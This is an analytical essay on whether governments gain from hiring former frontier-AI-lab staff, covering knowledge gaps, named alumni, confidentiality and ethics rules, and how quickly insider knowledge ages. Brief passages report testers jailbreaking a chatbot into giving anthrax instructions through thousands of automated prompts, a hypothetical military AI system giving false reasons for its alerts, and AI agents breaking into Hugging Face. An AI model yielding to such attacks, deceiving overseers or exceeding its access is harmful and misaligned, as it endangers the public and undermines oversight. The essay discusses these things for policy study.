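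Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that laws that apply to everyone, such as those on fraud, negligence and contract, can handle most new technology, and that lawmakers should rarely add to them. He says legislatures can't gather the detailed and fast-changing information that a good technology-specific rule requires, so they end up writing rules before the issues are settled, and the largest companies shape the result. If he is right, the best laws are those that legislators can write without insider knowledge.

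Courts still need this knowledge later, when they apply the law. To decide whether a lab was negligent, a judge must find out what the lab knew and what a careful lab would have done. The court can get that evidence from documents and expert witnesses, so the legislature doesn't need it in advance. But courts mostly act after the harm has happened, so they are a weak safeguard against a catastrophe.

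*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, describes technical thresholds as imperfect but often necessary. Policymakers should start from the outcome they want, choose a threshold that serves it, and arrange to replace the measure as well as the number if the threshold stops working. They need technical literacy to choose the measure, but they also need private facts to choose the number, because the legislature has to know which models would fall on each side.

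The facts that insiders know about frontier models keep changing. Developers can now improve a model's answers by letting it use more computing power on each question. Bengio and colleagues note that this may weaken thresholds based on training compute, since a model's abilities improve while its training compute stays the same. Outsiders can measure some of this effect on released models by giving them more computing time, but only the lab and its chosen testers can measure it on an unreleased model. Requiring labs to report such facts every year would probably help a legislature more than relying on one former employee's memory.

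A lab may present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a given use. Suppose it claims that its model can't help a novice make a pathogen because staff removed the relevant material from the training data. A technically literate official can ask what they removed and how they tested the result. To check the answers, someone has to see the filter, which is part of the lab's recipe, and the results of any tests that went badly, which are private facts.

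The official would also want to know whether the lab set its standard for acceptable risk before it saw the results, and whether anyone on the safety team objected. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with access close to an employee's, could see some of this directly. Even then, the official would have no agreed standard to apply. Bengio and colleagues observe that there is no established way to validate the risks that developers accept before a release.

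UK AISI's work shows how far evaluators can get without knowing a model's training recipe. According to The New York Times, its staff have found major safety gaps in every leading model they tested. In one session, four of them asked a chatbot how to make anthrax. When it refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it gave them step-by-step instructions. They also got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours.

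This took skill in choosing attacks and persistence when they failed, both of which testers can learn on any model they can access. A successful attack refutes a claim that the safeguards hold, whoever carries it out. Insider knowledge helps more after an attack fails, because someone who knows how the safeguards work can make a better final attempt.

Testing is also getting harder as models take on longer tasks. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that earlier methods checked only whether an AI agent had booked the right flight. An evaluator who doesn't look at every step can miss a serious mistake. People have to read those steps, and CAISI has a small staff.

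Policymakers have the least time to get the knowledge they need during an incident. The Institute for Law & AI describes a hypothetical crisis in which a military system that watches for threats starts raising alert levels without good evidence and gives false reasons for it. The government brings in specialists, who find that the system has been learning from live data for months and now treats minor exercises as signs of an attack. The specialists need the system's logs and training history, enough experience to know where to look, and a quick answer about who can switch it off. A demand for documents would not supply all of this in a day or two, and hiring that takes months would be too slow.

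Politicians, by contrast, mostly need to know what to ask. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the British minister for AI. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked what reporting duties apply to such incidents, whether voluntary commitments are still enough, and how confident the government is in developers' own tests. Those are good questions, and she needed no inside information to write them. To answer the last one well, the minister would need to know how developers run their tests.

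Governing therefore requires insider knowledge mainly for handling emergencies and judging safety claims. A few small agencies do most of that work, while legislators spend more of their time on the tasks that least require such knowledge.

### Two gaps

The knowledge gap between an official and a lab employee has two parts. The public gap is between the official and a well-connected outside researcher, and published work and conversation can close it. The lab gap is between that researcher and the employee. Buck guessed that the lab gap was worth about two and a half months to him.

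Nobody seems to have measured the public gap, but a rough calculation shows how the two might compare. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. That is at least a threefold increase. If it continued at a steady rate, the length of task t months later would be

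30 × 3^(t/12) minutes

An insider two and a half months ahead of outside researchers would know of systems that can do tasks of about 38 minutes, while an official a year behind those researchers would still be thinking of ten minutes. Catching up to the researchers, at 30 minutes, would correct an error of 20 minutes, and catching up to the insider would correct another eight. At this rate, any official more than about three months behind the researchers would gain more from the first step than from the second. Buck's figure isn't strictly a delay, so the calculation shows only the rough scale.

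Policymakers also have reason to close the gap in publicly available knowledge first. An official can't do much with a lab's private test results without knowing what the tests measure. Managers who can't judge technical candidates can't tell which former lab employee has the knowledge they need. And because major laws usually take years to pass, insiders' lead of two or three months will be gone long before a new law takes effect, though it could still be decisive in an emergency.

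Averages may mislead because one private fact can matter more than a great deal of general understanding. OpenAI's engineers knew that a technique in GPT-6 Astra would make the model's reasoning harder to check, but outsiders learned of it only shortly before the release. An official as well informed as the best outside researcher would have learned of it just as late.

One way to find out which gap in policymakers' knowledge matters more would be to review past policy mistakes and ask whether a well-read outsider could have prevented each one. Researchers had published their doubts about watermarking, so officials who were enthusiastic about it lacked knowledge that was already public. Uncertainty about how many models cross California's threshold comes from a lack of information held inside the labs. Two cases are too few to settle the question, but fifty might be enough.

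An experiment would be better still. Officials who had taken a technical course, outside researchers and people who had recently left labs could all judge the same set of safety claims, some known to be false. If the former lab staff caught many errors that the researchers missed, the lab gap would matter more than the calculation suggests. The gap would also matter more if labs began holding back their best models for longer.

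### Deferring to technologists

*The Crisis of Technical Deference in AI Policy* (Mittelsteadt, 2023) argues that governments already listen to technical experts too much. Mittelsteadt, himself a computer scientist, wrote it at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre. He pointed out that 22 of the 26 members of the White House's AI advisory committee were technologists, academic computer scientists or Silicon Valley executives. AI affects medicine, transport, jobs and copyright, and people who build models have no special authority on any of these.

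Mittelsteadt's main example is a task force that studied whether the government should provide researchers with computing power and data. Congress required its 12 leaders to be technical experts. They produced a 104-page report with detailed plans for running such a service, but spent only two paragraphs on whether researchers faced the problem it was meant to solve. He regards that as a question for economists. He adds that computing costs are usually not a serious barrier to entry. This is hard to reconcile with the cost of training a frontier model, but it doesn't undermine his point about who should have asked the question.

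The pattern he described has since changed, at least at the top of the US government. According to the Associated Press, President Trump's first AI advisers in his second term, David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, were experts in technology investment, not in evaluating models. Both have stepped down, and the president's new Super Intelligence Force is under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Mittelsteadt might count Sacks and Krishnan as Silicon Valley insiders, but few people would now say that computer scientists run American AI policy.

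Supporters of technical training reply that officials defer to experts because they can't question what experts tell them. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told Transformer that congressional staff come to him saying only that their boss wants to do something on AI. Staff who know that little rely on company briefings. Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $6 million on lobbying last year, Google $16.5 million and Meta $26 million, though not all of it went on AI. On this view, general technical literacy lets officials know what to ask, which answers to distrust, and when a claim that sounds neutral favours one side.

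This is a good argument for literacy but a weaker one for hiring lab alumni. Officials who can't judge what a company's witness says can't judge what a former employee says either, and may defer to the former employee instead. Even officials who are literate enough to recognise a doubtful claim may be unable to check it without access to the lab's evidence.

Mittelsteadt accepts that government has too little technical capacity, but objects when technologists take the top posts and crowd out everyone else. He favours teaching the technology to people who already know government, and cites a State Department trial in which diplomats study a critical technology for several years in return for credit towards promotion. Someone with that training could question a lab's lobbyists and its former engineers with equal confidence.

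## What former lab staff bring to policy work

The argument for hiring lab alumni depends on their having the knowledge government lacks. Enough of them have moved into policy to check this against individual careers. Four of the people in the table took or accepted government posts, and two advise from outside. The last column is an inference from each person's job and leaving date.

| Person | Work at the lab | Left | Policy role | What they could have carried |
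|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Ran OpenAI's language model alignment team | Early 2021 | Head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, from April 2024 | Craft, old recipes |
| Geoffrey Irving | Led safety research teams at OpenAI, then DeepMind | OpenAI 2019, DeepMind early 2024 | Chief Scientist at UK AISI | Craft, organisational knowledge, some recipes and private facts |
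| Jade Leung | Worked on governance at OpenAI | 2023 | Chief Technology Officer at UK AISI and the prime minister's AI adviser | Organisational knowledge, some private facts |
| Collin Burns | Safety researcher at OpenAI, then Anthropic | By April 2026 | Chosen to direct CAISI in April 2026, replaced within days | All four components |
| Miles Brundage | Policy researcher, then led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team | October 2024 | Founded a non-profit that promotes outside audits of labs | Organisational knowledge, some private facts |
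| Daniel Kokotajlo | Governance researcher at OpenAI | April 2024 | Runs the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress | Organisational knowledge, some private facts |

None of the six worked mainly on pretraining. They came from safety and policy teams, perhaps because people who worry about AI's risks are more likely both to join those teams and to leave for government. These six prominent people are not a representative sample, and UK AISI employs other, less visible staff from technology companies.

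### Inside the testing institutes

At OpenAI, Christiano worked on alignment, which means getting a model to behave as its makers intend. He co-wrote a 2017 paper on training AI systems from human preferences, a precursor to the post-training that labs now use. He left OpenAI before ChatGPT existed, more than three years before he joined the government. FedScoop's *Commerce adds five members to AI Safety Institute leadership* notes that he founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, after leaving. A team there tested GPT-4 before its release and later became METR.

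According to NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)*, Christiano's government job was to design and run tests of frontier models, especially for abilities that matter to national security. The non-profit's work is closer to that than anything he is known to have done at OpenAI. He probably gained much of his research skill at OpenAI, but someone who had spent the same years at the non-profit and never worked at a lab might have done the government job nearly as well.

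Christiano's appointment met resistance for a different reason. VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* cited two anonymous sources who said that employees of NIST, the standards agency that houses the institute, had threatened to resign. They feared that his ties to effective altruism, a movement that puts great weight on preventing an AI catastrophe, would compromise the institute's objectivity. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists said he understood the scientists' apprehension, but called Christiano "extremely qualified" for the work the president had ordered on chemical, biological and nuclear risks. Christiano was still in the post in July 2026, under a different president.

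Irving's *Why I joined AISI* is the fullest account of why a senior lab researcher would move to government. He writes that safety research was progressing too slowly compared with AI, and that technical work close to policy was even shorter of people than safety work in general, particularly senior people. He thinks most people at the labs mean well but that the market constantly pushes them to put speed ahead of caution. He was also uncomfortable that safety work inside a lab speeds up AI progress as well as making it safer.

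When Irving was deciding whether to join UK AISI, he asked what he would do there, since other staff already covered evaluations. Somebody asked what he thought, and he filled a whiteboard with topics. He now spends most of his time on safety cases for loss of control. These set out which arguments for safety might work for models of different strengths, from those too weak to do severe harm to those strong enough for misalignment to matter. He also advises on evaluations and joined the British delegation to the AI summit in Seoul. His post is a recruitment pitch, so he had reason to be cheerful, but it mentions no secret method or unreleased model, and it suggests that UK AISI gained a research agenda from him more than a set of facts about DeepMind.

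Leung's title, Chief Technology Officer of an institute full of machine-learning researchers, is misleading because at OpenAI she worked on governance, not on training models. People who work in governance learn how a company writes its safety commitments and who can overrule them, which is useful to an adviser whose prime minister has to negotiate with the same companies.

UK AISI and CAISI both have lab alumni in senior technical posts, but UK AISI has had far more effect. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that OpenAI's published documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list several weaknesses that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. UK AISI is much larger and better funded, and it appears to have more influence within its own government. Its interim director came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, rather than from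 a lab.

CAISI was only peripherally involved when the Trump administration imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable. Its staff seem to have tested the model days before it went offline, and its director reportedly received a briefing on the model's abilities, but the decision resulted from a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. The government had people who understood the model but did not have to listen to them, and hiring more former lab staff into CAISI would not have changed that.

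### The Burns appointment

Collin Burns was the alumnus with the most recent experience. At OpenAI he was lead author on *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), a study of whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. He then moved to Anthropic, and in April 2026 the Commerce Department chose him to direct CAISI. Two accounts differ on what happened next.

The Washington Post reported that the White House pushed Burns out. According to MeriTalk's summary, officials asked him to resign after the White House realised that he had worked for Anthropic. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, cites the Post in a letter to the Commerce Secretary and says that Burns lasted four days. Transformer gives the same figure and attributes the removal partly to the administration's antipathy toward Anthropic.

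The department describes an ordinary change of plan. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the department was still completing Burns's paperwork when it selected Chris Fall, a scientist who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve. A spokesman said that Fall brought the scientific leadership the centre needed, but gave no reason for dropping Burns. Mitchell's article first said that Burns would leave CAISI, but its publisher, the Daily Signal, later withdrew that line.

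The accounts agree that the department chose Burns and replaced him within days, but they differ on whether he had started and why he left. The political background favours the Post's version, since Anthropic had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology and the Secretary of War had declared the company a supply chain risk. The department's later statements don't help its credibility. When Fall resigned in July, a Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that his appointment had always been temporary, but the April statement had called him simply "the next Director". Khanna asked the department to justify Burns's removal specifically and to reply by 1 September.

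If the Post is right, the White House objected to Anthropic and not to lab experience in general, since Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, kept his job. That is still a problem for the case for hiring alumni, because the recent Anthropic job that would have made Burns useful to CAISI also seems to be why he lost his position there. He was the only one of the six who might have known private facts about a model the government was worried about then. Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026, so he may have used it, depending on when he left.

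### Advising from outside

Alumni who stay out of government can speak more freely, and they have mostly offered judgements about how labs behave. Brundage spent more than six years at OpenAI and left partly because the company had put growing limits on what he could publish, according to *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024). He also thought that people often dismiss industry warnings about AI as hype. He said that no frontier lab was ready for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, and that OpenAI's own leaders would not find this controversial. Only someone who had spent time with those leaders could have described their view, and doing so revealed no trade secret.

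Kokotajlo's main contribution was similar. *Articles about recent OpenAI departures*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes him as saying, "I gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership". His loss of trust is evidence about the company from someone who had joined hoping it would behave more responsibly as it got closer to AGI. But trust is a judgement, and colleagues who saw the same events stayed.

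Jacob Coxon, the former lab employee with the largest recent effect on American policy, has never held a policy job. He did research for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, then resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reports that his posts reached over 100 million people overnight and that Senator Bernie Sanders responded by promising a bill to pause AI development. According to the Associated Press, Trump made a series of policy changes after the resignation, though many other events that month could have prompted them.

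Coxon's claim that the companies care more about beating each other than about safety is organisational knowledge, while his claim that AI will soon be able to hack anything is a forecast. The audience mostly heard the two claims together, but lab staff's forecasts deserve less weight than their factual reports, even when the person has resigned.

### Why the category is too broad

A "former OpenAI employee" may have tuned the data mixture for a flagship model or drafted replies to Senate committees. A pretraining engineer knows training recipes, a policy officer knows which commitments the company takes seriously, and a safety researcher knows how a model's behaviour goes wrong and which fixes failed. An agency that wants help with a compute threshold should look for a pretraining engineer, while one that has to judge a safety case needs a safety researcher, possibly together with a policy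 officer.

Devin Kim is an example of an engineer who moved into policy. He was an early employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, where he led work on the tools for post-training its Grok models. In June 2026 he became president of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, which announced the appointment in *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026). The centre values his ability to explain technical matters to other audiences. But to head a new institute meant to explain frontier AI to the Pentagon and Congress, it chose a former naval officer and congressional staffer, and it made a former acting Commerce Secretary chief operating officer. It evidently thinks this work requires knowledge of government.

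Suchir Balaji's case shows what insider knowledge can contribute to policy on its own, and where it falls short. He spent nearly four years as a researcher at OpenAI, left in August 2024, and accused the company of breaking copyright law by training on material from the web. He used mathematical reasoning to link a model's output to its training data. An outsider could not easily have made the argument about data with the same authority. His legal conclusion carried less authority, because he was a computer scientist and many copyright lawyers think OpenAI has a good defence.

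Labs also restrict information internally, as Buck notes, so two people who left in the same month may know very different things. An employee's view can narrow over time. Brundage began by working on safety testing methods and national and international governance, but by the end he worked only on preparing for superhuman AI, so his knowledge of how OpenAI tested its models was probably older than his leaving date suggests.

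Among frontier labs, Irving worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, Burns at OpenAI and Anthropic, and the other four people in the table only at OpenAI. CAISI has had testing agreements with companies including xAI, Google and Microsoft, but nobody in the table came from xAI or Microsoft. This matters less for skill in testing models, which applies to any company's model, than for organisational knowledge, which may not transfer at all. Someone who assumes that Google works like OpenAI could be confidently wrong.

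### What alumni may say and do

Officials who used to work at a lab usually can't openly use the training methods they remember. Labs bind their staff to confidentiality, and the duty normally continues after they leave. American trade-secret law protects someone who discloses a secret in confidence to a government official, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. The exception doesn't cover disclosures made only to help an official understand a training method.

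Confidentiality mainly restricts sharing technical methods and private facts. It can't stop a former employee from using her judgement, and much organisational knowledge concerns habits and attitudes that no contract describes precisely. Suppose a former safety researcher now works at CAISI, and a lab claims to have filtered dangerous biology out of its training data. She may not be free to describe how the filter worked when she was there, but she can tell her colleagues to ask how much dangerous material got past it in trials, and to be suspicious if the lab can't answer quickly. Her experience helps the government make a precise request for private facts, which the lab itself then provides.

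In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper, whom Willison quotes, described an OpenAI exit agreement that went much further than confidentiality and forbade former staff to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed was a breach. Those who refused to sign or later broke the terms could lose all the shares they had already earned, probably worth millions of dollars. Kokotajlo did not sign the additional confidentiality terms. After Piper's report, OpenAI said it would drop the non-criticism clause from its standard paperwork and release former staff from it, except where the promise was mutual.

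It was still unclear whether former OpenAI staff already in government were bound by non-disparagement agreements. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024) estimated that more than 500 people might have signed one, of whom five had publicly said that OpenAI had released them. The post argued that it was hard to trust people under such terms to evaluate or regulate AI. Its list of former staff included Christiano and Leung, but it did not show that either had signed. Irving replied in the comments that he had never owned OpenAI shares and had never, to his knowledge, agreed to such a clause, which suggests that OpenAI did not impose it on everyone.

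Five announcements out of 500 are weak evidence that OpenAI left most people bound by agreements not to criticise it, because most of those it released would have had no reason to announce it. The worry was still sound, because outsiders can't distinguish a tester who is barred from criticising a company from one who has found nothing to criticise. A government can only tell which it is by asking about such agreements before it hires.

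A person who had worked at OpenAI in 2017 said in *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that the company's email freed them from its bans on criticizing it and recruiting its staff, "but nothing else". Former employees can now say that OpenAI handles safety badly, but may be unable to reveal a document that proves it.

Owning shares in a lab can also limit a former employee's credibility. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, or become his, and that he had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation. This makes him more credible than a shareholder who says that AI is about to transform everything, but he could still be biased for other reasons, such as having joined a lab because he expected AI to be powerful.

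US criminal law bars federal officials from working on matters that affect their own investments unless they sell those investments or get a waiver. Ethics rules also generally bar new officials, for a year, from working on matters in which a recent employer is a party, unless the agency authorises the work. Testing a company's model under an agreement with that company would probably count as such a matter. As director of CAISI, Burns might have had to stay out of decisions about Anthropic until the spring of 2027, and by then much of what he knew would have been out of date.

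These rules are meant to prevent favouritism, but they work against the main reason for hiring people who have just left a lab. An agency can waive the one-year rule, but a waiver for someone fresh from a lab is the kind critics would attack. Part-time appointments are another option, but they are also limited. *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Sacks left the White House after using the 130 days of service allowed to him as a special government employee.

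Advisers outside government face no such rules, but they must decide what to accept from their former employers. OpenAI offered Brundage funding, computing credits and early access to its models. He had not decided whether to accept, because doing so might compromise his independence or appear to. Early access would have renewed the inside knowledge he was about to lose, but only OpenAI, the company he planned to comment on, could provide it.

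### Contacts or expertise

Economists have studied a related question about lobbyists. Clients could be paying for knowledge of an issue or for an introduction to people in power. In *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014) tried to separate the two using American lobbying reports from 1999 to 2008, which name the lobbyists, the issues they worked on and what clients paid. They counted a lobbyist as connected to a politician if the lobbyist had donated to that politician's campaigns, then looked at what happened when politicians changed committees.

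Bertrand and colleagues found that lobbyists tended to follow the politicians they had donated to when those politicians changed committees. For example, a health care lobbyist might take up defence issues after a politician moved from the health committee to the defence committee, which suggests the lobbyist was selling access rather than health expertise. They also found a group of specialists whom even politicians of the opposite party listened to, so expertise had some value. But clients paid a premium for connections more consistently than for expertise.

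Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012), in *Revolving Door Lobbyists*, studied people who had worked for a senator before becoming lobbyists. When the senator left office, the revenue these lobbyists brought in immediately fell by 24% and stayed lower. Their knowledge of policy and procedure had not changed, so the lost revenue must have paid for access.

These results apply only partly to lab alumni in government. A lobbying client needs a particular politician to act, whereas an agency that hires a former lab researcher wants information and judgement. The premium also reflects what clients will pay for, which isn't necessarily what improves policy.

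Contacts could still explain much of an alumnus's value, because friends inside a lab pass on news. Buck gets some of this news without having worked at a lab. If contacts matter most, government could hire well-connected outsiders, and an alumnus would lose value when her friends changed jobs, as the lobbyists did. Contacts and expertise are also harder to separate here than in lobbying. If Collins and Evans are right that fluency in a field fades without regular conversation with its specialists, contacts help maintain expertise.

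The testing institutes could run a version of the committee test by comparing how many flaws each tester finds in a former employer's models and in other companies' models. A tester who outperforms colleagues with no lab experience on every company's models has general skill, while one who outperforms them only on the former employer's models has private information or helpful contacts there. The institutes would have to let people test their former employer's models, which American ethics rules discourage, and run many more tests per person than CAISI's small staff could manage.

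Another worry is that officials who hope to return to industry will go easy on it. The evidence is mixed. *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes* (DeHaan, Kedia, Koh and Rajgopal, 2015) examined 284 civil cases involving 336 lawyers at the US financial regulator. On average, enforcement was tougher when the lawyers later joined firms that defend such cases, perhaps because toughness showed those firms their skill. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018), however, found that patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them.

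Court cases put a lawyer's skill on public display, while outsiders seldom look at a patent examiner's many routine decisions. Testers of frontier models could be in either position. Those whose findings appear in a lab's system card can build a reputation by catching problems. CAISI stopped publishing its assessments in June 2026 (on the administration's orders, according to Transformer), so its testers now have less to gain in public from being thorough.

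### From government to the labs

People also move from government to labs, bringing knowledge that the companies want. Dean Ball was the main author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan while at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. He then worked at a think tank and joined OpenAI on 6 July 2026, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Brings In Ex-Trump AI Advisor Dean Ball*. He leads a small team that helps the company's leaders shape its policy on frontier AI, including its relations with governments. In a June interview with Page (2026), *Two Drinks with. . . The Trump Adviser Headed to OpenAI*, he warned that "crazy and destabilizing" things might happen.

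OpenAI had been hiring former government officials for years. Its earlier recruits include Anna Makanju, a national security official under President Obama, and Ronnie Chatterji, a former chief economist of the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI. Chatterji took over the economic research that had been under Brundage, who was leaving OpenAI to influence policy.

In The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, Ball blames the government's reaction to Anthropic's Fable partly on too little familiarity with frontier AI, and partly on real security concerns and politics. He has an interest in the subject because he works for OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, although his criticism of the restrictions favours Anthropic. By hiring him, OpenAI gained someone who can explain how the White House reaches such decisions.

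The study by Blanes i Vidal and colleagues applies more directly to these moves than to lab alumni in government, since it followed people who had left public service. Former officials also face looser limits than lab alumni on using what they know. American law restricts how soon senior officials may lobby their old agencies, but mostly lets them advise a company behind the scenes. Their knowledge of which officials matter and what persuades them is rarely legally secret, so a lab can use it from their first day.

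## How quickly insider knowledge goes stale

A government may take six months to hire a former lab researcher, and its ethics rules may bar her from working on matters involving her old employer for a year after she leaves the lab. The last premise in the argument for hiring lab alumni is that enough of their knowledge stays current through these delays.

### Out of date or merely public

Insider knowledge can go stale through obsolescence, when it stops being true of the models and companies a government now has to deal with, or through diffusion, when other people learn it. Either process makes the knowledge less useful to a rival lab or a trader on a prediction market, who wants to know things that others don't. Only obsolescence makes it less useful to a government adviser, because her advice doesn't get worse when more people know the facts behind it.

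The scaling results of 2022 are an example of diffusion. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic already knew them when DeepMind published, so publication ended their advantage. An adviser who had learned the results inside a lab could still rely on them, and could discuss them more openly because a duty of confidentiality doesn't normally cover what has become public.

Insider knowledge can become obsolete even if it never becomes public. Someone who left OpenAI in early 2024 might have known that labs used about a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. That was right when she left, but within a year or so it was probably badly wrong for the newest models.

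The spread of insider knowledge does affect what expertise a government should pay for. Once a fact is public, a well-read outsider can supply it without a recent lab employee's conflicts of interest. That is a reason to hire the outsider, but it doesn't make the former employee's advice wrong.

Whether a fact is out of date also depends on what it is used for. Knowing what a lab's best model could do in 2022 is of little help to an official drafting a rule today, but a court deciding whether the company was careless that year needs to know it. Suchir Balaji's account of how OpenAI used material from the web will stay relevant for as long as the copyright cases last, even if the company's methods change.

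### What a lead of two and a half months implies

Buck guessed that a job inside a lab would be worth about as much to him as seeing 2.5 months ahead. If that figure is treated as a delay, what someone knows when they leave a lab would stay exclusive for roughly 2.5 months.

Suppose that every piece of news reaches well-connected outsiders exactly L months after lab staff learn it, and that new pieces arrive at a steady rate. On the day an employee leaves, she knows everything that outsiders will learn over the next L months. If she hears nothing more from inside, the share of that news that is still exclusive t months later is

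1 − t / L

until t reaches L, and zero after that. With L at 2.5 months, she has 60% of it left after one month, 20% after two, and none by the middle of the third.

In practice some secrets get out in days and others last for a year. A more forgiving version assumes that each remaining secret has the same chance of getting out each week, and that the average delay, L, is still 2.5 months. The share left after time t is e^(−t/L), or 67% after one month, 30% after three, 9% after six and less than 1% after a year. On either version, someone who leaves in September and loses touch has little exclusive news by the end of December.

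The calculation treats Buck's figure as an average delay, though he meant it as a measure of value. It also counts every piece of news equally, although the most important secrets may last longest. OpenAI kept GPT-4 to itself for about seven months and o1 for about ten. An employee who left soon after either model existed would have had something valuable to tell a government for much longer than three months. If labs start to hold back their best models again, L will grow.

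The comparison is also with a well-connected researcher, and a former insider's news would stay fresh for longer to an official who is further behind. The calculation covers only news, not skills such as diagnosing a failing training run, which an engineer keeps after a model she worked on has been released.

### How fast the models change

Nobody seems to have directly measured how long lab staff's knowledge stays accurate, for instance by asking a group of former employees the same questions every few months. Existing measures track related things, such as how soon a better model appears.

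Knowledge of which model is best goes out of date quickly. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports an analysis based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. GPT-4 led the index for about a year. Since Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the lead has changed 17 times, and the median leader has lasted about seven weeks. New leaders have also been improving on the previous ones by smaller margins, so an adviser who names the wrong leader may not be far wrong about what the best models can do.

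Knowledge of what models cannot yet do lasts a little longer. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, found that time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. UK AISI's May 2026 post *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* put the doubling time at 4.2 months for a stricter horizon, based on an 80% success rate.

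At one doubling every four months, the tasks that models can handle become about 2.8 times as long in six months and eight times as long in a year. At METR's faster rate, they become about 17 times as long in a year. A former employee who still pictures the models she last used would misjudge the length of task that current models can finish by the same factor, nearly always by underestimating it. METR's current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the size of the recent error is hard to check.

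The lag between open-weight and closed models is evidence of how quickly AI capabilities spread. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on the index, according to Epoch AI. An earlier edition of the same comparison gave three months. Hacking ability spreads more slowly. An October 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that the leading open-weight model on cyber tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

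These lags depend on the tests and on the models' country of origin. Interconnects, a newsletter that follows open models, estimates that the gap on Epoch's index has been three to seven months since DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. It warns that the index and a similar comparison by CAISI run models in simple, standard set-ups rather than in the harnesses their developers trained them to use. Epoch AI found that Chinese models, some of them closed, had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14.

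The lag between closed and open-weight models measures how long an ability stays in the hands of a few companies. Once an open-weight model has the ability, an official can have somebody download the model and test it, and no longer needs a former employee to describe what such a model can do. The lag is a poor measure of how fast methods spread, because distillation can copy an ability without the methods that produced it.

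Efficiency gains come closer to measuring how fast recipes age. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that among the most efficient models, the compute needed to reach a given ability falls about ninefold a year, although its estimates range from threefold to fortyfold. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They found that shared advances, which raised efficiency across the field, cut the compute needed for a given benchmark score by a factor of 7.5 between the first and last parts of that period. The midpoints of those parts are about 20 months apart, so the rate was between threefold and fourfold a year.

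The best training recipe available when an engineer left a lab still works a year later, but the best current one might need a ninth of the compute for the same result. If she estimated how much compute a hostile group would need to train a dangerous model based on the old recipe, her estimate could be nine times too high.

Mertens and colleagues also found that some know-how stays within companies, with company-specific methods explaining 14 to 18% of the differences in performance between models. They estimated one fixed advantage for each company over the whole period, so their result cannot show whether a company kept the same secrets for two years or kept replacing them. They also calculated training compute with the formula for pretraining, which leaves out post-training, where many of the newer secrets are.

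### What companies do about it

Each lab has to guess how long its secrets will be worth protecting. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, recalls that the company introduced a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. The Financial Times first reported the embargo in April 2025. DeepMind presumably thought that delaying rivals by six months was worth annoying researchers who had joined to publish. It may never publish work it considers more valuable, so the embargo is mostly evidence about secrets of middling importance.

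A non-compete clause stops a departing employee from joining a rival for a set time, so it covers everything the employee knows, not just what they might publish. Fortune (2025) reported that DeepMind was enforcing clauses of six to 12 months on some AI researchers. Goodwin Procter's *UK Non-Competes* (2026) explains that English courts uphold such a clause only if it goes no further than is reasonably necessary to protect a legitimate business interest. The law firm adds that sensitive information can be hard to separate from a person's experience, which is one reason a court might accept a non-compete when a confidentiality agreement would not be enough.

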